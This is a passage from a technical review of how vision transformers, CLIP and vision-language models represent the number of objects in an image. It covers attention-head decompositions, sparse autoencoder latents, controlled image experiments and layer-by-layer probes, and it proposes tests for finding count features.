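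There were six types of image. Circles varied in size or had a constant size, total area or total circumference. The constant-area and constant-circumference images each came in two versions, one with filled circles and one with outlines only. The table gives the percentage of errors on new images of the same type with 1, 2, 6 or 7 circles, averaged over ten training runs. Guessing would give 50% errors.

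| Image type | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-T | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying size | 3.3 | 11.8 | 0.4 | 12.6 |
| Constant size | 0.0 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 18.6 |
| Constant area, filled | 0.9 | 20.1 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Constant area, outlines | 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 36.6 |
| Constant circumference, filled | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Constant circumference, outlines | 9.3 | 37.9 | 6.8 | 37.9 |

The ViT did far worse than ResNet and Swin, and on some types it was no better than the simple feed-forward network. Swin is also a transformer, so attention itself is not the obstacle. A standard ViT has a weaker built-in bias towards treating neighbouring patches as related, and 400 images are very few to learn this from. Che and colleagues likewise found that a small ViT learned to count more slowly than a small convolutional network.

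All four networks had their highest error on outlines with a constant total circumference. If the lines have a fixed thickness, these images contain about the same amount of white however many circles there are. A network then can't use total white area or total outline length to tell "few" from "many", although it could still use the size of any one circle. The result suggests that in the other conditions, the networks relied on the amount of white.

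The transfer tests support this. Kajić and Nematzadeh trained networks on one type of image and tested them on another, and the networks often failed. Some called every image "few" or every image "many". Others, trained on filled circles with a constant total circumference, gave reversed answers, calling small numbers "many" and large numbers "few". The geometry explains how that could happen. If n equal circles have a total circumference C, each has a radius of C/(2πn), and their total area is

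n × π × (C/(2πn))² = C²/(4πn)

Seven circles therefore cover only a seventh of the area that a single circle covers in its own image. A network can do well in training by learning that less white area means "many". On circles of constant size, where more circles cover more area, the same rule gives the wrong answer almost every time. Kajić and Nematzadeh suggest this explanation themselves.

Training on five image types and testing on the sixth gave better results, especially for ResNet and Swin, but the networks still failed on constant-circumference outlines. Varied training evidently makes it harder for the networks to rely on a single cue that correlates with number.

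Kajić and Nematzadeh also plotted the vectors from Swin's last layer before the "few" or "many" decision. In one case, a Swin trained on constant-area images classified new images of constant-size circles badly, but its vectors for those images formed clusters ordered by number. Total area increases with number when the circles are all the same size, so the plot doesn't show whether the vectors encode number or area. Kajić and Nematzadeh take the clusters as a sign that the vectors could support number discrimination that the classifier doesn't achieve, which is possible and would resemble the gap between CLIP's probe accuracy and its zero-shot accuracy.

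### Image pairs with the same or different numbers

Since the bisection networks started from random weights, they can't show what CLIP's pretraining on captions contributes. In *Does Language Stabilize Quantity Representations in Vision Transformers?*, Rivière, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained encoders without training anything on top of them: four ViTs trained to classify ImageNet-21k photographs, and the image encoders of five OpenCLIP models. They hypothesized that learning number words makes an encoder's representations more alike for images with the same number of objects and less alike for images with different numbers.

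The images showed either 1 to 32 white rectangles or 7 to 28 white dots on a black background. For each number, Rivière and colleagues drew ten pairs of images with the same number of items and ten pairs with different numbers. They took the class token after every layer and computed the cosine similarity of the two images in each pair. They then used a regression to estimate how similarity depended on number, controlling for the difference in total area.

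Across all models and layers, image pairs with the same number of objects were more similar than pairs with different numbers, by 0.016 on average. Each additional object of difference lowered the similarity by about 0.002. These effects are small, which fits the earlier finding that CLIP's vectors for different numbers of circles lie close together, but they are statistically clear, so the remaining differences are not just noise.

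The effect of number was slightly stronger in the CLIP encoders. The advantage of same-number pairs was 0.006 larger (p = 0.03), and the drop per additional object was 0.0008 larger. Rivière and colleagues call the difference quite small and present it as initial support for their hypothesis.

Controlling for total area does not remove every property that varies with number. The total area of the rectangles was chosen at random, regardless of how many there were, so images with more rectangles had, on average, smaller ones and a greater total edge length. A pair with different numbers usually differs in these properties too, and an encoder that responds to item size or edges would show the same effect.

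Sensitivity to number also increased with depth, but this is less informative than it seems because the class token starts out identical for every image, so the image's properties can have little effect on similarity in the earliest layers. Aota and colleagues got their best counts mostly from the middle blocks, but they probed the average of the patch tokens, which contain information about the objects from the start.

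Rivière and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also weakened by a difference in training data. The CLIP models were trained on about two billion image-text pairs and the others on about 14 million images. If more data made an encoder more sensitive to everything, the CLIP encoders should also have responded more strongly to differences in area. They did not, and for rectangles the classification models were more sensitive. This is some evidence against a pure effect of data size, but larger and more varied training data could still help with number in particular.

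The ViTs in this comparison also learned from category names, so the study compares training on captions with training on labels, rather than training with and without language. CLIP's encoders also outperformed label-trained ViTs in Radford and colleagues' CLEVR probes. An encoder trained without captions or labels, such as DINOv2, would be a better baseline for measuring the effect of language.

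## The attention head in CLIP labelled as counting

Comparing whole class tokens can show that CLIP's encoder is sensitive to number, but not which part of the encoder is responsible. Gandelsman and colleagues divided CLIP's image vector into the contributions of individual attention heads and labelled one head "Counting". It is head 10 of layer 23 (L23.H10) in an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. Numbering starts at 0, so layer 23 is the last of 24. The text descriptions behind the label mention written numbers more often than groups of objects, so the label is weaker evidence of a count feature than it sounds.

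### Splitting the image vector into a sum

The final class token is its starting value plus everything that the attention steps and MLPs have added to it. The linear map P into the space shared with captions preserves sums. The image vector is therefore

P·(starting class token) + Σ P·(attention result of each layer) + Σ P·(MLP result of each layer)

OpenCLIP also applies layer normalization just before the P projection. Gandelsman and colleagues compute the normalization's mean and standard deviation for each image and include them in the terms, so the sum stays exact.

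The attention terms divide further by head and token. A head gives token i a weight α_i and multiplies that token's vector z_i by a matrix W, so the head contributes the sum of α_i·P·W·z_i over all tokens. For an image 224 pixels on a side, ViT-L/14 has 257 tokens and 24 layers of 16 heads, which makes 98,688 attention terms. Each term is a vector in the same space as the captions, so researchers can compare any term or group of terms with text.

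This is useful for studying counting because CLIP's preference for one caption over another is also a sum. Suppose one head adds 0.004 in favour of "five dogs" over "three dogs", while everything else adds 0.010 in favour of "three dogs" (the numbers are invented). CLIP then picks "three dogs", even if the image shows five dogs and the head's contribution was right. So CLIP can be poor at zero-shot counting even if one of its heads represents number well.

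To find which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their average over ImageNet's validation images and measured how much zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell. They did this for all the MLP terms at once, and separately for the terms in which the class token attends to itself.

| OpenCLIP encoder | Full model | MLP terms averaged | Class token's own terms averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
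| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% |

Averaging the attention terms of all but the last four layers also made little difference to accuracy, but averaging the last four as well made it fall sharply. So most of the direct effect on the image vector comes from the 64 heads in layers 20 to 23.

However, these results are about naming objects. Different terms could matter for choosing between "three dogs" and "five dogs", because a change that affects only number words would hardly show up in ImageNet accuracy. The method also leaves out indirect effects. The late heads average patch tokens that earlier layers have already processed, so a late head could pass on information about number that an earlier layer computed.

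### How TextSpan describes a head

Gandelsman and colleagues described each of the 64 heads with an algorithm they call TextSpan. It works like this:

1. Run a large set of images, such as ImageNet, through CLIP and keep the head's contribution to each image vector.
2. Encode a pool of candidate descriptions with CLIP's text encoder. Keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space the head's contributions span.
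3. Take the dot product of each description with every contribution, and choose the description whose dot products vary most between images.
4. Subtract from all the contributions, and from all the remaining descriptions, whatever lies along the chosen description.
5. Go back to step 3 and continue until there are 60 descriptions.

If the first sentence chosen is "Image with six subjects", the head's output varies a lot along the direction of that sentence, but images with six subjects may not necessarily have the highest values. A head that only distinguished one object from several could produce the same first choice.

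The later choices are even harder to interpret, because the algorithm has already removed part of each sentence's vector. If "Image with four people" had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with "Image with six subjects", only 44% of its vector's length would remain after the first round. The remainder could represent "people", "four rather than six", or some difference in wording.

A head's label also depends on the pool of candidate descriptions. Gandelsman and colleagues built a pool of 3,498 sentences by asking ChatGPT for general descriptions of images, then for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. The label has to come from this pool, so a head that responded to the total area of the objects, for example, would get whichever sentence fit best.

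As a check, Gandelsman and colleagues reduced each late head's contribution to the part its 60 descriptions could express, and replaced all other terms with their averages. ImageNet accuracy was still 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. But each head's matrix W has a rank of only 64, so its output can vary in at most 64 independent directions, and 60 descriptions cover nearly all of them. With as few as 10 descriptions per head, the ChatGPT sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random directions. This is better evidence for the descriptions as a set, but little evidence for any one label.

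### Numerals and groups in the same head

The table gives the top five descriptions for L23.H10 and for two heads in layer 20 that also have numbers among theirs.

| Rank | L23.H10 ("Counting") | L20.H4 | L20.H12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image with six subjects | Image with a pair of subjects | Photo with grainy, old film effect |
| 2 | Image with four people | Image with five subjects | Detailed illustration |
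| 3 | An image of the number 3 | Image with a trio of friends | Serene beach sunset |
| 4 | An image of the number 10 | A photo of an adult | An image of the number 10 |
| 5 | The number fifteen | Image with a seven people | An image of the number 5 |

Three of the five descriptions for L23.H10 are about numbers themselves. "An image of the number 3" is a more natural caption for a picture of a printed 3 than for a picture of three dogs. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so groups of exactly ten or fifteen must be rare, but the collection includes digital clocks, odometers and sports jerseys. Printed digits are therefore a more likely source of the variation along "The number fifteen" than groups of fifteen things.

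The head may respond to both digits and groups. CLIP's training would encourage this, because the word "three" occurs in captions for both. If the head added the same vector for a printed 3 as for three dogs, that would help explain why searching for a number can return an image with that number printed on it. But the head could also use separate directions for the two, since it has 64 available. After TextSpan removed the two descriptions about groups, number descriptions still explained some variation. This is consistent with separate directions, but also with a single code in which 3 and 10 differ from 4 and 6.

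L20.H4 looks more likely to respond to the number of objects. Four of its five descriptions give a group size, and none mentions a numeral. But the descriptions tend to be about people, so this head may respond to whether a picture shows a couple, a group of friends or a single adult.

### What Gandelsman and colleagues tested

Their paper demonstrates L23.H10 with only one example of image retrieval. They measured the similarity of two images by the dot product of a single head's contributions, and found the four nearest neighbours of a given image. The neighbours showed black-and-white objects when they used a colour head, and two objects when they used the counting head.

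One example can't establish much. Two is the easiest group size to recognise, and pictures of two objects often share a layout, with one object on each side. Gandelsman and colleagues did not measure how often the neighbours had the right number of objects. They also did not vary the number while controlling size, area or type, or compare groups of objects with printed digits.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the labels of other heads by removing those heads. In the Waterbirds dataset, which pastes photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, CLIP often mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird. They replaced the contribution of each head they had labelled as responding to location with its average across images. For ViT-L/14, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five trials.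 A label from TextSpan can therefore predict what a head contributes, at least when several heads share the label. They did not test whether removing L23.H10 changes accuracy on number captions.

### Number directions in the weights

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dependence on a set of images by examining the weights of the same ViT-L/14 instead of its responses. It applies singular value decomposition to each head's matrix W, which splits W into up to 64 parts. Each part has an input direction u, an output direction v and a strength σ. Given a token's vector z, the part measures how far z points along u, multiplies the result by σ, and adds that much of v to the output.

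The method describes an output direction in words by mapping it into the caption space and approximating it as a weighted sum of a few of the about 1.35 million phrases in ConceptNet. The algorithm picks one phrase at a time, favouring phrases similar to the part of the direction not yet explained and, less strongly, phrases similar to those already chosen.

For the strongest output direction of L20.H4, the algorithm chose "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". All five describe two of something, including packs and cards as well as people. TextSpan's first description of the same head was "Image with a pair of subjects". The two methods used different pools of text, and only one used the head's responses to images, so their agreement is good evidence that this head can add something like "two" to the image vector.

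The bonus for similar phrases makes the five look more alike, although it rewards "girls" as much as "two". A more serious limitation is that the weights show what a head can add but not which images make it do so, because the contribution also depends on the attention weights and on how well the tokens match u. L20.H4 could add "two" whenever a picture resembles a wedding portrait or a boxing match. A direction for "two" alone is also not enough to count as a feature for number.

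The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* gives detailed results for six heads of ViT-L/14. L23.H10 is not among them, but L23.H4, a head in the same layer that the supplement labels "people", also has directions related to group size. One of its input directions matches "father and daughter" and "two children", and the corresponding output direction matches "vocal quintet" and "five man group". Information about group size therefore seems to be spread over several heads, including some with a different main role.

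The supplement also describes a head labelled "numbers" in MobileCLIP-L/14, a CLIP variant with a different training recipe. These are some of the phrases that match its strongest directions:

| Label of the direction | Matching phrases |
|---|---|
| 4 | "45", "four books" |
| 8 | "78", "group of eight" |
| 6 | "56", "six copies" |
| 1 | "110 proof", "11", "101st" |
| 32 | "23", "32 bit" |

The phrases in each row share digits, not quantities. A code for quantity would put 45 close to 44 and far from four, and it would not place 23 especially close to 32. This head seems to mainly represent written numbers, and "group of eight" may match only because it contains the word "eight". However, CLIP-style text encoders supply the vectors for all these phrases, so the confusion of 45 with four could come from the text encoder instead of the head. In either case, a match with "four books" is not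 evidence that a head responds to four objects. The same doubt applies to "Image with six subjects" as a description of L23.H10.

Gentile and colleagues also edited the model by changing the strengths σ. On Waterbirds, setting σ to zero for background-related directions raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%, compared with 68.0% for removing whole heads. They also strengthened task-related directions and weakened the others, which raised accuracy by at most one point on flowers, aircraft and textures. They did not try this on counting, where one could strengthen only the "two" direction of L20.H4.

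### Counting heads in other vision transformers

DINOv2 and similar models have no text encoder that could be used to label their heads. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) addressed this in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* by translating each component's contribution into CLIP's space. They trained one linear map per component so that the translated contributions for an image add up to a vector close to CLIP's vector for that image. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, so that directions in which a component varies a lot remain important after translation.

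They then scored each component on eight features: colour, texture, animal, person, location, pattern, shape and fabric. For colour, they took the text vectors of phrases such as "blue color" and "green color". The score measures how closely a component's contribution follows the whole image vector within the space those text vectors span. Number was not one of the eight features, so the study doesn't show whether DINO, DINOv2 or the others have a counterpart to L23.H10.

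Balasubramanian and colleagues found that in most of the models they studied, many components encoded the same feature. In the larger ones, Swin and MaxViT, individual components often responded weakly to a feature but together represented it well. They therefore argue for ranking components by importance instead of giving each one a fixed role. If number follows the same pattern in CLIP, L23.H10, the head labelled as counting, may not be the only head that contributes to counting, or the most important one.

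It would be simple to add phrases such as "three objects" and "five objects" to their method, but a low score would be hard to interpret. The maps are trained to reproduce CLIP's image vectors, which change very little with the number of objects. DINOv2 could therefore represent the count clearly and still score low, because training would not have pushed the maps to align that count with CLIP's number words.

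### Setting digits against objects

A direct test of L23.H10 would start with images in which the number of objects differs from the digit shown. The table shows how the head's contribution should behave under four hypotheses.

| The head responds to | Three objects or six | A printed 3 or a printed 6 | Six objects with a printed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | Output differs | No difference | Same as six objects |
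| Written numbers only | No difference | Output differs | Same as a printed 3 |
| Both, in one shared code | Output differs | Output differs in the same way | A mixture of three and six |
| Both, in separate directions | Output differs | Output differs in another direction | Six in one direction, 3 in the other |

The object images would need the usual controls for item size and total area. They should include objects other than people, because the description "Image with four people" could reflect a response to people rather than to number. They should also include numbers well above two, because a head could distinguish one object from several without distinguishing larger numbers from each other. Running the same test on all 64 late heads would show whether the result is specific to L23.H10.

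Even a head that passed might have little influence on CLIP's answer. To measure its influence, one could take an image of three dogs and replace the head's output with its output for an image of five dogs, matched for covered area and layout. If CLIP uses the head to choose number words, the score for "five dogs" should rise relative to "three dogs", while the score for "dogs" relative to "cats" stays the same. L23.H10 is convenient for this test because it is in the last layer. Only that layer's MLP comes after it, so almost nothing could compensate for the swap.

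Removing the head would be less informative. Accuracy on CountBench could fall because CLIP had lost information about printed digits, which sometimes reveal the answer in web images.

Amplifying the head would be a more practical experiment. In the invented example with the dogs, tripling the head's contribution from 0.004 to 0.012 would outweigh the 0.010 from everything else and correct the answer. But if the head mainly responds to digits, amplifying it should make CLIP more likely to choose "three" when an image shows six objects and a printed 3.

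## Sparse dictionaries and the search for count features

An attention head may respond to several things at once, as L23.H10 perhaps does to printed digits and groups. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a network's vectors down more finely, writing each as a combination of a few latents from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each latent corresponds to one recognisable property of the image. If a vision transformer has a count feature, a single latent might isolate it. At least two published latents have labels that suggest a number of objects, but the researchers who found them did not test either on images with controlled counts.

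### How a sparse autoencoder works

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Stevens, Chao and colleagues trained SAEs on the patch tokens of CLIP and DINOv2. For a token's vector x, their SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc turns the 768 numbers of x into 24,576, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. The results are the latents' activations, f. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's own fixed vector, a column of W_dec, and adds everything up to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises

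‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_j

The first term penalizes errors in the approximation, and the second penalizes active latents, so most stay at zero. To use invented numbers, a patch with a dog's ear in front of grass might have one latent at 2.1, another at 0.8 and the remaining 24,574 at zero. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations.

Training does not assign meanings to latents, so researchers usually collect the images that activate a latent most and look for something they have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) scored each image by the number of patches on which the latent was active. This introduces the area confound into the naming, because a close-up of one dog can score as high as a photograph of a whole pack.

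### Dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2

Two other groups trained large dictionaries. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of a small CLIP encoder. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses class tokens, mainly from DINOv2.

| Study | Encoder | Training vectors | Latents |
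|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32, every layer | Class and patch tokens | 49,152 per layer |
| Lim and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16, second-to-last layer | Class and patch tokens | 49,152 |
| Stevens and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B, second-to-last layer | Patch tokens | 24,576 each |
| Olson and colleagues | DINOv2, all 40 layers | Class token | 12,288 per layer |

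Stevens and colleagues found CLIP latents that group images by meaning. One responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, and another to both photographs and cartoons of crashes. They found no comparable latents in DINOv2. The comparison rests on a few hand-picked examples, but it adds some support to the idea that captions could link a printed 3 to a group of three people.

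Olson and colleagues tested whether latents match general categories. For each latent, they found the smallest category in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, that contains every ImageNet class that activates the latent. They then calculated what share of that category's classes activate it. Of 491,520 DINOv2 latents, 479 scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions. Some of these latents matched whales, warships or woodwind instruments. A linear classifier also did slightly better on ImageNet with the latents than with the original vectors (83.84% against 83.23% for DINOv2, and 81.85% against 79.67% for CLIP). The latents therefore preserve the information needed to name objects, but these results don't establish that they preserve the number of objects.

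Joseph and colleagues measured steerability, or how precisely a latent can change CLIP's output. They set one latent to a fixed activation on all patches and compared CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before and after. The score is the sum of the squared changes in probability, averaged over images. It is close to 1 if steering moves all the probability to one word, and about 1/n if steering spreads the probability evenly over n words.

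They tested 12,000 latents from the last layer at an activation of 150, beyond which nothing changed. Of these, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single concept. Across the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of latents were steerable. A similar share of individual neurons was steerable, but there are far fewer neurons than latents. When they sampled a quarter of each, steering the neurons reached about 50 of the 5,000 words, and steering the latents reached about 550.

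A latent that raised the nine words from "two" to "ten" equally would score 1/9, or 0.11, and barely count as steerable. But a latent could push CLIP towards "five" without ever responding to five objects, because in steering, researchers set the latent's value, which may be far outside its normal range. Joseph and colleagues mention no count latent among their examples.

### Latents labelled "three" and "multiple round objects"

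One of the two candidates comes from Han, Kim and Kwak's *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025). They trained an SAE for every layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 and noticed that some latents are most active on patches that don't show what the latent seems to represent. For example, a latent they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of floor, but spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image caused the activation.

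Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 latents of each layer by hand. Non-local latents were rare in the early layers and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. One of the non-local latents they give as examples is labelled "three". A count could plausibly appear as a non-local latent, because the number of objects is a property of the whole image and attention can copy it to any token.

To find what causes a latent to activate, Han and colleagues trace the activation backwards through the network and estimate how much each image patch contributed. They check these estimates by inserting patches into a blank image, starting with those that contributed most. This restored the activation much better than inserting the patches on which the latent was most active.

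The same method could help to show what the "three" latent responds to. If it attributes the latent's activation to a printed 3, the latent responds to writing. If it attributes the activation to three separate objects, the latent may respond to their number, but a latent for dogs would also show attribution to all three dogs in an image. Inserting whole objects one at a time would be a better test. A latent for exactly three should peak at the third object and fall at the fourth, whereas a latent for dogs or for covered area should not fall. Han and colleagues do not report what their "three" latent responds to, or how it behaves with two or four objects.

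The other candidate is latent 0 in layer 6 of CLIP ViT-B/16, which *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) labels "multiple round objects". It is part of a chain of latents that leads CLIP to recognise a tennis ball. Edges on both sides of the ball feed a latent for a round object, then the one for multiple round objects, and finally one for balls. The description of this chain mentions only one tennis ball. If the image contains no others, the latent doesn't need multiple objects to activate, and "multiple" only describes the images that activate it most strongly.

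The researchers behind this study labelled about 6,600 latents by hand, 200 for each layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a ViT trained on category labels. They sorted them into eleven groups, such as lines, colours, objects and positions, with no group for number. Some of the latents do concern written numerals:

- numbers on a clock face, in CLIP
- readings on the dial of a scale, in DINOv2
- Roman numerals on a switch, in the label-trained ViT

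DINOv2 developed latents for numerals without training on any text, so an encoder doesn't need captions to develop them. The researchers also describe latents in the middle layers that respond to the space between two objects. These might help with individuation, since a row of n separate objects has n − 1 gaps.

Latents for printed text could help explain CLIP's counting scores. Joseph and colleagues compared photographs with and without a misleading word written on them and found 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary, associated with the writing. Suppressing these latents raised accuracy on three sets of images with misleading text, from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67%, and 54% to 79%, and lowered accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.7 points. Repeating this on CountBench would show how much of CLIP's score depends on printed numbers, if these latents cover digits as well as words.

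Only two candidates have turned up, but the searches were small. Suppose a layer has 3,000 latents, of which five follow the number of objects. A random sample of 200 would miss all five about 71% of the time. If the five were among 49,152 latents, the sample would miss them all 98% of the time. The lack of reported count latents is therefore almost no evidence that none exist.

### Why a dictionary could miss a count

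All of these dictionaries were trained mainly on ImageNet, where most photographs show one main object. A latent for seven objects would rarely improve the approximation of a vector, so training is unlikely to produce one.

Most of the training vectors are also patch tokens. In ViT-B/16, only one token in 197 is the class token, so a latent useful only there would affect about 0.5% of the training vectors. Stevens and colleagues left out the class token and chose λ by looking at the latents each setting produced. This probably favours latents that are easy to recognise from a few patches, such as blue feathers. Olson and colleagues avoid the imbalance between patch and class tokens by training their dictionaries on class tokens.

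A count may also be too weak for an SAE to represent. Suppose a vector has a component of size a along one latent's direction, and no other latent overlaps with it. The part of the loss that depends on this latent's activation f is (a − f)² + λf. It is smallest at f = a − λ/2 if a is larger than λ/2, and at f = 0 otherwise. The SAE therefore leaves any component smaller than λ/2 in the error, x − x̂.

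Rivière and colleagues found that number has only a slight effect on class tokens. Joseph and colleagues' dictionaries with 64 active latents per token left between 17% and 32% of the variance unexplained, which could easily include an effect that small. Fitting one probe to the reconstruction x̂ and another to the error x − x̂ would show where the count information is.

The SAE could also split the count across many latents. If CLIP represented "two dogs" and "two cups" in different directions, the SAE would need 900 latents to cover nine numbers and a hundred kinds of object, and each latent would rarely be active. Someone looking at the top images for the "two dogs" latent might well label it "dogs" and miss the count.

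Top images are a poor guide to number in other ways too. If a latent's activation rose by the same amount with every object, its top images would all show crowds. Researchers would probably label it "crowd", even though it would also distinguish two objects from three. They might label a latent that peaks at two objects "wedding", because many photographs of two people are wedding pictures.

Some statistics for sorting latents have a similar bias. Lim and colleagues calculated how evenly each latent's activation is spread over ImageNet's classes. Among the interpretable latents, those concentrated on few classes had the most distinctive meanings, but a count latent should be active for many unrelated classes. A count latent would also score low on Olson and colleagues' measure. For example, a latent for pairs that was active for 60 of the 1,000 classes would score 0.06 if the only category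 containing them all was the whole of ImageNet.

### Testing a candidate latent

A direct test starts with pictures of one to nine objects. With six kinds of object, three rules for their size and 50 layouts for each combination, this takes 6 × 9 × 3 × 50 = 8,100 images. On a canvas 224 pixels wide, the rules for n objects could be:

- Fixed size: every object is 40 pixels wide.
- Fixed total area: every object is 120/√n pixels wide, so a single object is 120 pixels wide and each of nine is 40.
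- Fixed total outline: every object is 180/n pixels wide, so a single object is 180 pixels wide and each of nine is 20.

The next step is to plot the latent's activation against the number of objects. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* includes similar curves for latents that detect bent lines, plotting activation against the angle of the line. Those curves use the highest activation on any patch, which would not work for number because a latent for dogs could have the same maximum with one dog as with nine. Summing over the patches would be worse, since it would turn any latent for "dog here" into a count, as in the invented example with 196 patches. The activation should therefore come from a single token, preferably the class token.

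The table shows how three invented latents would respond under the first two rules. Each cell gives the activation for fixed size and then for fixed total area. The last row gives the share of variation in activation that the number of objects explains, calculated over all nine numbers.

| Objects | Latent for number | Latent for total area | Latent for total outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 1 / 3 |
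| 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 9 | 4 / 6 |
| 9 | 9 / 9 | 9 / 9 | 9 / 9 |
| Share explained by number | 100% | 23% | 88% |

The two rules are enough to show that the latent for area doesn't follow number, but not to show this for the latent for outlines, which rises with number under both. Adding the third rule lowers the outline latent's share from 88% to 54%, because under that rule its activation stays the same however many objects there are. In practice, no latent would reach 100%, but one that follows number should have a high share and similar curves under all three rules, whether its activation rises steadily or peaks at one number.

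If 49,152 latents are tested at a significance level of 1%, about 490 would pass by chance even if none of them responded to number. Researchers should choose candidates using four of the six kinds of object and test them on the other two kinds in new layouts. If a latent varies with the number of dogs and cups but not with the number of shoes and keys, it is at best a count feature for certain objects. Pictures of printed digits would show whether a latent also responds to written numerals.

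A latent that passes would be good evidence for a count feature, but CLIP might still not use it to choose captions. Stevens and colleagues have a method that could test this. They compute the latents, change one of them, decode the result and add back the original error x − x̂. Everything else cancels out, so the edited vector is

x′ = x + (f′ − f)d

where f and f′ are the latent's old and new activations and d is its decoder vector. When they lowered a "blue feathers" latent for a photograph of a blue jay, a classifier trained on CLIP's class token changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

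The swap suggested for L23.H10 would also work for number here. In an image of three dogs, one could set the latent to its average activation for five, which would keep it within its normal range, unlike a setting of 150. The invented similarities below show what should happen if CLIP uses the latent for number, and what should happen if the latent only represents dogs.

| Caption | Before | After editing a count latent | After editing a dog latent |
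|---|---|---|---|
| "three dogs" | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.272 |
| "five dogs" | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.265 |
| "three cats" | 0.190 | 0.186 | 0.185 |
| "five cats" | 0.183 | 0.189 | 0.178 |

Editing the count latent changes CLIP's choice from "three dogs" to "five dogs", while the dog captions still lead the cat captions by 0.072. Editing the dog latent increases that lead but doesn't change the number chosen. Equally large edits to random latents would provide a baseline. Joseph and colleagues used such a baseline when they removed latents for blond hair, which CLIP was relying on to classify gender. Removing them raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 77.78% to 81.11%, whereas removing random latents hardly changed it.

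Researchers should also ablate the latent by fixing it at its average activation over all nine numbers. If CLIP depends on it for number, accuracy should fall on number captions but not on object names. If nothing changes, other latents may still contain the count. Joseph and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Waterbirds, where removing background latents raised worst-group accuracy only from 22.43% to 24.61%. Removing latents more freely raised it to 36.6%, with some losses in other groups. They suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to separate in earlier layers, before they mix with others. Number is also spread across the whole image, so ablating one late latent may not remove it, and any count information in x − x̂ would remain in the edited vector.

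## Layer-by-layer probes in vision-language models

CLIP outputs only a similarity score, but a VLM answers in words. A small network called the projector converts the encoder's patch tokens into vectors that the language model can take as input. The language model processes them together with the question, and its output layer uses the final token's vector to score every possible next token. If a VLM answers "seven" for a picture of nine dots, the error could come from the encoder, the projector, the language model or its output layer.

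Several groups have therefore trained probes on the encoder and on the stages after it. They broadly agree that the encoder's output contains the count and that later stages lose it. There is good evidence that later stages cause many errors. The claim that the encoder has already computed the number has much weaker support, mainly because most of the probes were trained on objects of a fixed size.

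### Seven models on the same images

Fu and colleagues made 10,800 images for their benchmark, 1,800 for each of six conditions. Three conditions vary size and spacing, and the other three simplify the baseline images step by step. Apples, butterflies and human figures become plain coloured silhouettes, then coloured dots, then grey dots. Each image shows 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100 objects. The question listed these twelve numbers as options, so random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

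| Model | Image encoder | Language model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | InternViT | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.56% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 | None (text encoder) | 20.39% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ViT-L/14 | Vicuna-7B | 27.24% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | SigLIP | Qwen2-7B | 71.28% |
| InternVL3-8B | InternViT | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.21% |
| Qwen3VL-4B | Qwen3-ViT | Qwen3-4B | 77.73% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | Qwen3-ViT | Qwen3-8B | 83.97% |

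The two InternVL3 models both have an InternViT encoder, but the one with the larger language model scored 62 points higher. This suggests that the language model strongly affects the score, although each encoder was trained together with its language model, so the two encoders may have different weights.

Fu and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in accuracy each factor explains after accounting for the others. The choice of model explained 32.5% and the image condition 0.5%. But this analysis compares whole models, so it can't separate the effect of a better encoder from that of a better language model.

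The four best models were correct about 95% of the time for 1 to 4 objects, 86% for 5 to 20, and 52% for 20 to 100. They tended to undercount when there were more than 50 objects.

### Where the probes find number in the encoder

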